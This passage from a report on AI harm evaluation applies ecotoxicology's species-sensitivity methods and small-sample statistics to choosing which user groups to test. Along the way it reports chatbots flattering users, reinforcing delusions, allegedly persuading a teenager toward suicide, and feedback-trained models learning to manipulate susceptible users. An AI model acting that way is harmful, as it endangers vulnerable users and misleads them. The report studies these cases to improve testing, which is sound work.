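The nearest thing to a ruling on the central question comes from a Florida case against a different company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the federal court's decision that the app counts as a product where a claim concerns defects in the app, but not where it concerns the ideas expressed there. The decision allowed the claim to go ahead but did not establish that the app caused the boy's death. No jury decided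 that question, because Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

The lawsuits can't yet show what chatbots caused, but they can help a developer decide which people to consider in its tests. A credible allegation is enough reason to run a test, because testing costs little and doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

Minors are only some of the people at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in five of the early cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A developer who tested only with teenagers in mind would have missed three of them.

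**Many of the people at risk may have no diagnosis.** One plaintiff had bipolar disorder, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. But lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, describe a boy with no history of mental illness. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that at one large medical centre, 61 per cent of the patients whose psychosis seemed connected with a chatbot were having their first episode. A developer who looked for people with a known condition would therefore have missed many of the cases. The figure doesn't prove that first-episode patients are more vulnerable, since they may simply be a large share of the centre's patients or use chatbots more.

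**Harm can build up over time.** Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and, over about three months, persuaded him that life was suffering. It also allegedly kept the conversation going after he expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes two other plaintiffs who say months of conversation left them with psychosis. Tests made of single questions would tend to miss this problem, because most messages in such a history would look harmless on their own, and discussing Stoic views on death is fine for nearly every student.

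By October 2025 OpenAI was including long conversations in its difficult tests, and it estimated that its latest models stayed reliable in more than 95 per cent of them. This is the right kind of test, and a developer could extend it by starting with conversations about homework or philosophy and having the user's state worsen over several sessions.

Testing aimed at one group can also find failures in the safeguards meant for that group. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, with alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to switch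 on after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests were probably over by then. The testers responded that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a worried parent who links an account may get no warning for hours.

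OpenAI announced that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The article also reports that less than 2 per cent of them use it for more than three hours without a break. The second figure is more useful because it identifies the teenagers to test for first.

### AI-text detectors and second-language writers

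When a teacher runs a student's essay through an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote it, the student is a downstream party who never uses the system. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each successive word. Text written by a model tends to have low perplexity, but so does text written by people with a limited vocabulary in the language they are using.

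In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. They made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to about 12 per cent.

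The study was small, and the essays were short and came from a single Chinese website, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Any of the companies could have found the difference in an afternoon by collecting essays written before ChatGPT existed, when no student could have used it, and sorting the errors by the writer's first language.

Later results are much better. Turnitin reported in 2023 that its detector, which many universities use, wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of texts by English learners and 1.3 per cent of those by native speakers, among texts of at least 300 words. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the detection company Pangram, found no bias against non-native writers in their own product. Both results come from sellers, and since the 91 essays are public, any company can adjust its detector until it classifies them correctly. In *Artificial Writing and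 Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists with no product to sell, found that the best commercial detector made very few false accusations, but they tested it on material such as reviews, news and novels, not on essays by language learners. The 2023 error rate on the 91 essays is out of date for the leading detectors, though perhaps not for free ones or very short texts.

Even at a false-flag rate of 1.4 per cent, a student who submits ten essays a year would have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style will keep flagging it. Fewer students would then receive a false flag, but those students would receive repeated flags, and a teacher may well read the third as confirmation of the first two.

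### What the cases have in common

Several of the cases involved output that does little harm to the average reader, such as dieting tips, encouragement and Stoic philosophy, so a panel of average readers will approve of it. A tester has to ask who would be in danger if they followed the advice, and then score the output by how it would affect that person.

The people who were harmed also had little chance of getting the error corrected. Dutch parents could appeal, but the courts applied the same rule. A student can't prove that they wrote an essay alone, and someone in a delusion has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. When a team chooses whom to test, it should give extra weight to any group whose complaints would go to someone who can't fix the problem, or who would never complain.

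Feedback sometimes rewarded harmful output. Users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, and every allowance that Dutch officials reclaimed from an honest family counted as money recovered. In experiments published in 2024, models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate only the 2 per cent who responded well to manipulation. Developers should check whether harming someone could raise a success measure before they rely on it.

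Five famous cases are too few to show how common these features are, and other incidents lack some of them. Transcription software invented text for speakers with aphasia, though no one rewarded it for doing so, and some incidents harmed institutions that could defend themselves. The features are best used to help choose tests.

### Using incident databases

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), was inspired by aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a press article, and editors group articles about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news. A third, AIAAIC, also covers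 controversies over algorithms that are not AI in the current sense.

A developer will get more from these collections by searching for what a system does than for the kind of system it is. The team building the benefits assistant in the invented example would find little under "benefits chatbot", but would find the Dutch case and others by searching for "welfare", "eligibility", "fraud" and "wrong advice". For each relevant incident, the team records who was harmed, how the output reached them, what the developer had measured and what made the harm hard to undo. It then looks for the nearest equivalent on its own map and writes at least one test.

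The Dutch case might lead the invented team to ask whether the city requests a missing document or stops the whole payment when a claimant makes a small mistake because of the assistant's advice. The Tessa case is a reason to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and the GPT-4o update is a reason to stop treating satisfaction ratings as evidence of safety.

None of these incidents involves a legal guardian. The team could read every entry in all three collections without learning about the group its assistant harms most. The team found that group by working backwards from a missed payment.

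An incident database also can't show how often something happens. It contains no count of the people who used a system without trouble, and the number of articles about an incident mostly reflects how newsworthy it was. The press covers a suicide or the fall of a government, but usually not a person losing one month's housing support.

Incidents reported in other languages are also easier to miss, because most of the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. The Dutch ombudsman published his criticism in Dutch in August 2017, and Dutch journalists pursued the story for years, but much of the English-speaking world first heard of it when the government resigned in January 2021. A developer who relied on English-language news would have learned of the problem more than three years late. Lawsuits similarly overrepresent people who can reach a lawyer, usually an American one. Habib's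 family is the first from the Middle East among the 33 coordinated cases, and they waited three months for information from the Lebanese investigation before they found lawyers in the United States. They are probably not the only family in the region with such a complaint.

A team can correct for some of this by searching in the languages its users speak and reading ombudsmen's decisions, tribunal rulings and the complaints its own organization received before it used any AI. For the invented city, ten years of letters about stopped payments would probably be more useful than any international database. A team should never leave a group out of testing because a search found nothing about it.

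## Choosing which groups to test

After mapping recipients and searching for past incidents, a team can easily have fifty parties on its list and time to test only about a dozen. The parties it tests are its panel. The team will judge whether the system is safe for everyone else mostly by how it treats the panel, so how the team chooses the panel matters a great deal.

### The groups researchers usually choose

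Researchers who test AI systems for fairness mostly compare groups that discrimination law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024 and records how each one grouped its patients.

| Basis for the groups | Studies | Share | Examples |
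|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 | 90% | Sex, race, age |
| Socioeconomic | 14 | 19% | Insurance, income, education |
| Clinical | 10 | 14% | Other illnesses, tumour size |
| Institutional or technical | 4 | 5% | Make of scanner, location of hospital |

Some studies used more than one basis, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Nearly all the demographic traits were legally protected, but researchers studied some far more than others. Sex featured in 49 studies and race or ethnicity in 47, but no study looked at disability or at patients with limited English. Mahamadou and colleagues suspect that researchers often use whatever labels their data already contain.

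Protected groups belong in the tests, as the Dutch risk model's use of nationality shows. But a system can treat these groups equally and still fail others. Mahamadou and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a breast-screening system was fair across race, ethnicity and age but performed worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

At Stanford Health Care, the same researchers looked for groups by asking 28 patients, clinicians and developers whether each of three AI tools was more likely to harm some people than others. The answers yielded eleven groups, most of them clinical or socioeconomic.

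LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next blood test will show any change, so that doctors can skip tests they don't need. A clinician worried about patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed, because doctors want to keep testing them for several days even if their results look steady. HeartRead searches heart recordings for a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers pointed out that a pattern that suggests the disease in someone of northern European descent can be normal in a young Black athlete. SendOff predicts which patients are likely to be back in hospital within 30 days. A patient pointed out that people with limited English may misunderstand what medicines to collect, which could send them back to hospital for a reason the model doesn't account for.

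A breakdown by sex, race and age would have missed the people on blood thinners and those with limited English, and it would have grouped the athletes with all other young Black patients. But the interviews produced only suspicions. A developer did know that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for patients with diabetes or mental illness, but the study didn't measure how the tools performed for any of the eleven groups. All three tools also came from one health system. Still, it took only twenty interviews and two group discussions, none longer than an hour, to find eleven leads. Mahamadou and colleagues quote a software engineer from an earlier study who described the alternative, which is to release the model and find out "if someone raises hell online".

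### Why one sensitive group can't stand in for the rest

Choosing a panel is hard because the same group isn't always harmed most. Ecotoxicologists have this problem with species. They once had some hope of finding one that was always the most sensitive, but van Gestel, Loureiro and Zidar (2018), in *Terrestrial isopods as model organisms in soil ecotoxicology*, state that no species is the most sensitive to all pollutants. Sensitivity depends on how the chemical works and on whether the animal has the part it attacks.

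Within one family of chemicals, a single species can be a very good guide. Researchers have tested pyrethroids, a common type of insecticide, on more than 300 aquatic species. In *Overcoming Challenges of Incorporating Higher Tier Data in Ecological Risk Assessments*, Levine, Giddings and colleagues (2019) report that *Hyalella azteca*, a small freshwater crustacean, was the most sensitive species tested for every pyrethroid, and that 95 per cent of the insects and crustaceans were at least five times less sensitive. (Levine and several of the others worked for pesticide companies, which benefit if regulators treat *Hyalella* as an extreme case.) *Hyalella* is clearly the species to start with when testing a new pyrethroid.

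The standard test species can be nearly useless for a different insecticide. Laboratories everywhere use the water flea *Daphnia magna* to represent aquatic invertebrates, but *The European regulatory system for plant protection products* (Schriever, Jene and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it is insensitive to neonicotinoids. The European Union has therefore required tests of insecticides on additional species, such as midge larvae, for about 20 years. Yet *Daphnia magna* is highly sensitive to aniline, an industrial chemical.

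Convenience explains part of this. LaLone, Basu and colleagues (2021) note in *International Consortium to Advance Cross-Species Extrapolation of the Effects of Chemicals* that laboratories often picked their standard species because the animals were easy to keep and bred quickly. The convenient groups for AI developers are colleagues, students and people who do paid online tasks. Developers also cannot assume that the group worst affected in someone else's incident will be the most vulnerable to their own system. Second-language writers fared badly with early AI-text detectors, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same with a tool that reads heart recordings.

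### Predicting who is susceptible from a shared protein

Many chemicals do their damage by binding to a particular protein. If sensitivity depends on having that protein, an assessor can look for other species that have it too. The US Environmental Protection Agency built a free online tool, SeqAPASS, that does this by comparing protein sequences from public databases. These databases cover a huge number of species, including many that no laboratory has ever kept, and the comparison doesn't harm any animals.

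The user starts with the protein from a species in which the chemical is known to act on it. SeqAPASS then compares it with proteins from other species, in up to three stages:

1. It compares the whole protein. *In Silico Analysis of Cross-Species Sequence Variability in Host Interferon Antiviral Pathway* explains that the percentage similarity is the other species' alignment score divided by the score the original protein gets when matched with itself, times 100.
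2. It compares only the region of the protein that does the relevant work.
3. It compares the individual amino acids, the protein's building blocks, that the chemical needs in order to bind. This normally ends in a yes or no for each species.

*Inhibitory binding to plastoquinone B site on D1 protein of photosystem II* applies all three stages to weedkillers that block photosynthesis, starting with the target protein from a green alga. The cut-off for the whole protein was 56.27 per cent similarity, and the last stage relied on four amino acids where the weedkiller binds.

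*Assessing the Ecological Risks of Per‐ and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* makes clear that the method needs a known target. It would have been little help to the coho salmon while nobody knew how the tyre chemical killed them. A matching protein makes harm more likely but not certain. LaLone and colleagues stress that species differ in how much of a chemical they absorb and how fast they break it down, so an animal that gets rid of the poison quickly may be unharmed even with a perfect match.

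### Naming the mechanism of harm

The AI counterpart is to describe exactly how an output would hurt someone, work out which conditions a person must meet to be hurt that way, and then ask who else meets them.

| What goes wrong | Trait that makes it harmful | Who may share the trait |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert treats a steady result as likely to stay steady | A recent change in treatment | Patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed |
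| A chatbot agrees with whatever the user believes | A dangerous belief, and few people around to dispute it | People with delusions, isolated people who are becoming ill |
| The benefits assistant (invented) assumes that whoever is typing is the claimant | Somebody else does the typing | People with guardians, disabled children, hospital patients whose relatives apply for them |

The chatbot row is based on *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which proposes that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases can reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and leaving them more isolated. If that is right, the panel should include isolated people as well as people with a diagnosis. However, the framework is a proposal, and its evidence on severe cases comes largely from media reports.

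In the invented city, suppose a guardian asks which bank statements to send for his client. The assistant answers "your last three", the guardian sends his own, and the client's payment stops. Once the team recognizes that the assistant treats the person asking as the claimant, it can find affected people it had not heard about, such as a child whose mother claims on his behalf. The child and the guardian's client have little in common in age, health or income, and no standard set of categories would group them together.

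A mechanism is also easy to check, unlike in ecotoxicology, where it is much harder to change one feature of a fish and leave the rest alone. The team can write twenty questions in pairs that differ in one detail, such as "my savings" and "my client's savings". If the assistant gets only the second version wrong, the team has good evidence for the mechanism, and everyone who shares the trait moves up the list.

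But a team may miss some mechanisms, guess wrong, or find one and stop looking. It should therefore fill some places on the panel with parties chosen in other ways.

### Filling the places

Picking parties at random is a poor way to find a rare weakness. If 2 per cent of the parties on a very long list share a dangerous weakness, a random panel of 15 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.98 to the power of 15).

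Van Gestel and colleagues pass on some criteria for choosing a set of test species, and these carry over quite well to choosing groups. The species should differ in how they live, what role they play and how the chemical reaches them. The tests should measure responses that matter for the survival of populations. Every species should be tested under the same conditions so that the results can be compared.

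For a panel of twelve, the invented team might choose six parties by mechanism and three on the advice of caseworkers and the legal-aid office. It could add one that receives the output by an unusual route, such as the payment software, and draw the last two at random from the remaining parties. Two random picks won't catch much, but if one does worse than the parties the team chose deliberately, the team's reasoning missed something. Protected characteristics don't need separate places on the panel, because the team can vary age, sex and ethnicity within the test cases for every group of people.

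Small size is a bad reason to leave a group out. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", where the results for people with quite different problems cancel one another out. The team should rank parties by vulnerability first and deal with the statistics afterwards.

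It helps to decide beforehand what the tests are for. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps between groups, from confirmatory ones, which are meant to prove that a gap exists. Proving a gap requires accounting for everything else that could explain it, so it is most feasible for a few groups at a time. A sensible team would run exploratory tests for all twelve parties, using perhaps thirty cases each, and then confirmatory tests for the two or three that look worst.

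### What tested species reveal about untested ones

However well the team chooses, it leaves most of the groups on its list untested. Ecotoxicologists have the same problem on a much larger scale. Their main tool for it is the species sensitivity distribution (SSD), a curve they fit to the species they have tested and use to estimate how the others would fare.

Suppose laboratories have tested ten species and found the concentration that kills half the animals of each. The results, which are invented, are 14, 32, 50, 63, 79, 126, 158, 200, 316 and 724 micrograms per litre.

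1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each number, so that 100 becomes 2 and 1,000 becomes 3. Sensitivities vary so widely that they usually fit a bell curve better on this scale.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. Here they are 2.0 and 0.5.
3. Find the point on the bell curve with 5 per cent of species below it. On any bell curve, this lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.
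4. Convert back from logarithms to a concentration.

The result is the HC5, the concentration at which the SSD predicts that 5 per cent of species are affected:

HC5 = 10^(mean − 1.645 × standard deviation)

With these numbers, the HC5 is 10^(2.0 − 0.82), or about 15 micrograms per litre. The formula doesn't correct for the small number of species. The European Chemicals Agency asks for at least 10 species and preferably 15, according to *Species Sensitivity Distribution revisited* (Alamichel, Arbel and colleagues, 2026), and practitioners often use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the HC5.

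The curve is a good guide to moderately sensitive species but almost useless for extremely sensitive ones. The typical species in the example is harmed at 100 micrograms per litre. A species 1,000 times more sensitive would be harmed at 0.1, which has a logarithm of −1. That is 3 below the mean, or 6 standard deviations. On a bell curve, only about one species in a billion would be that sensitive. But *Advancing in vitro assessment of iodide uptake inhibition* notes that sensitivities to one chemical sometimes differ more than 1,000-fold, and the coho salmon differed from its close relative, the Chinook, by about that much.

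Testing the extraordinary species lowers the HC5, but not enough to protect that species. If it joins the other ten in the example, the mean falls to 1.73, the standard deviation doubles to 1.02, and the HC5 drops from 15 to about 1.1, which is still eleven times the concentration that harms it. One bell curve can't describe both the species that have the chemical's target and those that don't. Rizzi, Villa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Use of the Species Sensitivity Distribution Approach to Derive Ecological Threshold* that assessors who see such a split usually fit the curve to the sensitive species alone. Alamichel and colleagues propose a more flexible model that looks for clusters automatically. Both approaches work only if someone has already tested a few members of the sensitive cluster.

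Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025), in *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, measured how far off estimates from a small panel can be. They took 35 chemicals that had each been tested on more than 50 species, and read the true 5 per cent point directly from the full data. For each chemical, they drew 15 species at random 1,000 times and estimated the HC5 from those 15. With the bell curve described above, the middle estimate was typically about 1.2 times the true value. But on average across the chemicals, one panel in forty gave an estimate more than six times the true value, and for the worst chemical, one in forty was more than about 100 times the true value.

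For aniline, even the middle estimate was four to eight times too high. Water fleas are much more sensitive to aniline than most other species, and the researchers think the error arose when the draw left them out. Random draws are cruder than the panels regulators require, so real assessments may do better. Still, the aniline result is a reason not to take a good average estimate as evidence that no unusual group is missing.

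### Dividing by a safety margin

Regulators know that the panel is incomplete, so they usually add a margin by dividing the measured safe level by a number called an assessment factor. Rizzi and colleagues follow official guidance and divide the HC5 by 5. In the example this gives 3 micrograms per litre, which allows reasonably well for ordinary error but is still 30 times too high for the exceptionally sensitive species.

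To set a safe dose for people, toxicologists traditionally start with the highest dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. They divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The second factor began as a rule of thumb, and it is too small to protect someone who reacts at a fiftieth of the dose that affects a typical person.

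Scientists disagree about whether such margins are wide enough. Critics writing for Leopoldina, the German National Academy of Sciences, argue that the factors used for pesticides don't reflect how much species differ, and that regulators should use larger ones until they have revised the whole assessment. They also point to damage in natural landscapes at concentrations that the approval process had classed as safe. Schriever and colleagues, most of whom work for BASF, Syngenta or Bayer, reply that field studies of earthworms and experiments in artificial ponds have confirmed that the present approach is protective. They suspect that other pollutants, such as those from sewage and road runoff, cause much of the damage in streams. They add that a larger factor wouldn't prevent spills or illegal use.

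The companies gain from smaller factors, but their point about spills is correct. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about unusual species. A field study that includes many species can reassure us only about those species. A larger factor would not reliably solve this either, because nobody knows how large it would have to be. With diclofenac or the tyre chemical, one test on the right animal would have been more useful than any safety margin.

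### Could anyone draw such a curve for AI?

An SSD for AI would need a dose, a definition of harm, and the dose at which each of at least ten groups suffers that harm. No example appears to have been published, so the proposal below is untested.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to setting out the idea. They suggest studying AI somewhat as epidemiologists study air pollution, by looking at how intensely people use it, for how long, and who is more susceptible. They warn that more use may not always mean more harm, because moderate use could help people whom heavy use would hurt. An SSD doesn't account for benefits at low doses.

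There are at least three candidates for the dose.

**Error rate.** The team could work out what share of answers can be wrong before, say, 1 per cent of a group's members lose a payment in a year. If each member of one group asks a single question a year, and half of all wrong answers cost them a payment, the group can tolerate an error rate of about 2 per cent. Each caseworker's client might account for ten questions a year, but if caseworkers catch 99 errors in 100 and every error they miss costs a payment, the tolerable rate is about 10 per cent.

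**Turns of conversation.** *One Battle After Another* (2025) plots how many test conversations a model can keep going as instructions accumulate. The best models of the time lost half their conversations by about the 15th turn, and the others by about the 10th. The curves resemble a toxicologist's survival curves, but they measure each model's ability to follow instructions rather than harm to a group of users.

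**Time spent.** *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that people with very high usage reported more signs of dependence. Heavy use may create dependence, or dependent people may use ChatGPT heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that recorded how many minutes people spent with a chatbot each day and how problematic their use became. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day, but if they chose how much longer to continue, it is still unclear whether heavy use caused the problems or resulted from them.

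Harm is harder to measure than dose. Dead fish and stopped payments are easy to count, but psychological harm is not. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that developers can't monitor it directly because it depends on the person and can build up over many conversations. They instead trained software to detect eight risky behaviours in a chatbot's replies. Counting the replies that show these behaviours might measure dose better than counting minutes, though it still wouldn't measure the harm.

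Even with good data, the comparison with chemicals fails in several ways. All the fish in a pool swim in much the same water, but an AI system can give one group far more wrong answers than another, as the benefits assistant does to guardians, so the dose depends on who receives it. Parikh and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people with the same hours of use have had different treatments. Developers also keep changing their models, so a fitted curve could soon be out of date. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that a minor tweak can alter how safe a model is.

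Groups of people aren't much like species either, because a person can belong to several groups at once and there is no agreed list of groups to sample from. Above all, using the HC5 means accepting that 5 per cent of species may be affected. A regulator may be able to defend that for beetles, but a city could hardly defend an assistant that may be unsafe for 5 per cent of the kinds of people who rely on it.

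A team cannot replace the curve with a safety margin on the average harm rate, because a system can meet a stricter average while harming one group as much as before. Suppose the team in the invented city demanded an average rate ten times lower than the one it would otherwise accept. The rate would have to fall from 2.00 to 0.20 per cent, or from 4,000 lost payments a year to 400. The assistant could meet this target by eliminating lost payments for everyone except the people with guardians, 400 of whom would go on losing theirs as before.

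## Measuring harm in small groups and forecasting rare failures

Once a team has chosen its panel, it has to measure how often the system harms each group on it, which is difficult for small groups. In the invented city, people with guardians are 0.5 per cent of users, so a random sample of 2,000 cases would contain about 10 of them. If 4 of the 10 lost a payment, the team would measure a rate of 40 per cent. That is the true rate, but the team couldn't know that, because a different 10 people could easily have given a rate of 20 or 60 per cent.

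### How much ten cases reveal

A 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For 4 people out of 10, that means every *p* for which

|0.4 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

The interval runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many cases, and random sampling collects them slowly.

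| People with guardians tested (invented) | Lose a payment | 95% interval | Random cases needed to include this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17–69% | 2,000 |
| 30 | 12 | 25–58% | 6,000 |
| 200 | 80 | 33–47% | 40,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 36–44% | 100,000 |

Ten cases can still be enough to justify an investigation. If people with guardians lost payments at the same 1.81 per cent rate as everyone else, the chance that four or more out of ten would lose them would be about 2 in 100,000. The team can start looking for the cause before it knows whether the rate is 20 or 60 per cent.

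A smaller sample may miss the group completely. Each random case has a 99.5 per cent chance of coming from outside the group, so the probability that *n* cases all miss it is 0.995 to the power of *n*. The team needs 598 cases to bring that probability below 5 per cent, and even then the sample may include only one person from the group.

A test that finds no failures is also easy to over-interpret. Suppose the team tests *n* people from a group and none of them loses a payment. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

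Thirty cases without a failure are therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to about 10 per cent. A test of that size would almost certainly expose the guardian problem, but a group with a true rate of 5 per cent would still show no failures about one time in five. The team would need about 166 cases without a failure to show that a group does no worse than the 1.81 per cent for everyone else. A group exactly as safe as everyone else would have no failures in 166 cases only about one time in twenty, so a team that wants this kind of reassurance should plan for a larger sample and allow some failures.

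All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If a professional guardian asks the same question for each of twenty clients, the result is much closer to one independent case than to twenty. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* gives an example from speech recognition, with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond the separate effect of each. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared.

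### Deliberately testing more of the group

The simplest remedy is to take more people from the small group than its share would give. Suppose the invented team keeps its 2,000 cases but chooses 500 people with guardians and 1,500 others. On average, 200 of the first 500 and 27 of the other 1,500 lose a payment. The raw rate, 227 out of 2,000, is 11.4 per cent, which is far too high for the city as a whole because the sample contains fifty times too many people with guardians. Weighting each group by its real share corrects this:

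0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 1.8% = 1.99%

The margin of error on the overall rate grows only slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, while the interval for people with guardians shrinks from 52 points wide to about 9.

Finding the people takes the most work. The team has to know who belongs to the group, and 500 people is half of everyone in the city who applies through a guardian in a year. The people it chooses must also represent the group. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that an audit of a language model needs many queries per group, but that queries unlike those in real use can over- or underestimate the gap between groups. If the city recruited guardians through the legal-aid office, for example, it would mostly find people whose payments had already stopped.

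### Borrowing data from other groups

Sometimes there are no more people to add to a small group's sample. *A structured regression approach* reports 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80 in a set of 5,000 hospital patients. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity contain fewer than ten patients.

Other women over 80 and other Hispanic patients provide some information about those six. Structured regression uses this information by modeling each group's rate as a baseline plus adjustments for age, sex, ethnicity and medical history, and one more for the group's particular combination of these traits. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. Without a penalty, the method gives the same rates as measuring each group separately, and a very large penalty gives every group the same rate. The analyst chooses the penalty strength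 that gives the best predictions on data held back for checking.

The researchers tested this by drawing samples from about 74,000 hospital admissions and comparing each estimate with the rate in the full data. Structured regression and two older methods were much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

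The price is easiest to see in one of the older methods, empirical Bayes, which pulls each group's result towards the typical rate:

estimate = *m* + *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) × (observed rate − *m*)

Here *m* is the typical rate, *t* is how much true rates vary between groups, and *s* is the standard error for this group. Suppose that in the invented city *m* is 2 per cent, *t* is 2 percentage points, and ten cases give an *s* of 4.4 points. The fraction is then 0.17, so the method lowers the estimate for people with guardians from the observed 40 per cent to 2 + 0.17 × 38, or about 8 per cent. With 500 cases, the fraction rises to 0.91 and the estimate to about 37 per cent.

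Borrowing improves accuracy on average because most groups are fairly similar, but the most vulnerable group is the most likely to be an exception. In the speech data, structured regression moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates towards the middle. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of methods for estimating subgroup scores in educational tests, reports a similar problem. A standard hierarchical model gave efficient but overconfident estimates. A more conservative method gave more realistic intervals, but its estimates for extremely small groups were still less accurate when the borrowed data came from people unlike those in the group.

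An interval can also become narrower without any new evidence. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), making the starting assumptions ten times stronger narrowed one interval for the gap between groups from 0.25 to about 0.20. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an existing method that uses unlabelled data can give very precise but biased estimates when its assumptions fail.

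A team can reasonably borrow data across groups to get a better overall picture of many small groups, but it should print the raw counts next to the estimates. It should not judge a group safe because of an estimate based mostly on data from people outside that group.

### Adding synthetic cases

Evaluators can also generate extra test cases. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained a generative model on the real test data to produce more records for the small groups. For groups defined by two traits, this cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 20.3 to 11.9. They also trained several generators and used the disagreement between them to show how uncertain each estimate was.

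This is another form of borrowing, since the generator fills gaps with patterns it learned from everyone. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real cases. The invented team could generate 1,000 records from its ten people with guardians, but if none of the ten had a joint bank account, probably few of the 1,000 would have a realistic one. Putting *n* = 1,000 into the interval formula would then give a narrow but meaningless range. Their experiments used tabular data such as medical and bank records. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a simulated user, which has its own weaknesses.

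### False alarms from testing many groups

If each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a group that is no worse off than anyone else, twelve independent tests have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). A team that tested all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no traits should expect about 51 false alarms.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With twelve groups, the team flags a group only if its *p*-value, the chance of a result at least that bad in a group no worse off than everyone else, is below 0.42 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The team ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* where the *p*-value is no larger than *k* × 5% / 12, and flags every group up to that position. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5 per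 cent of the flags will be false.

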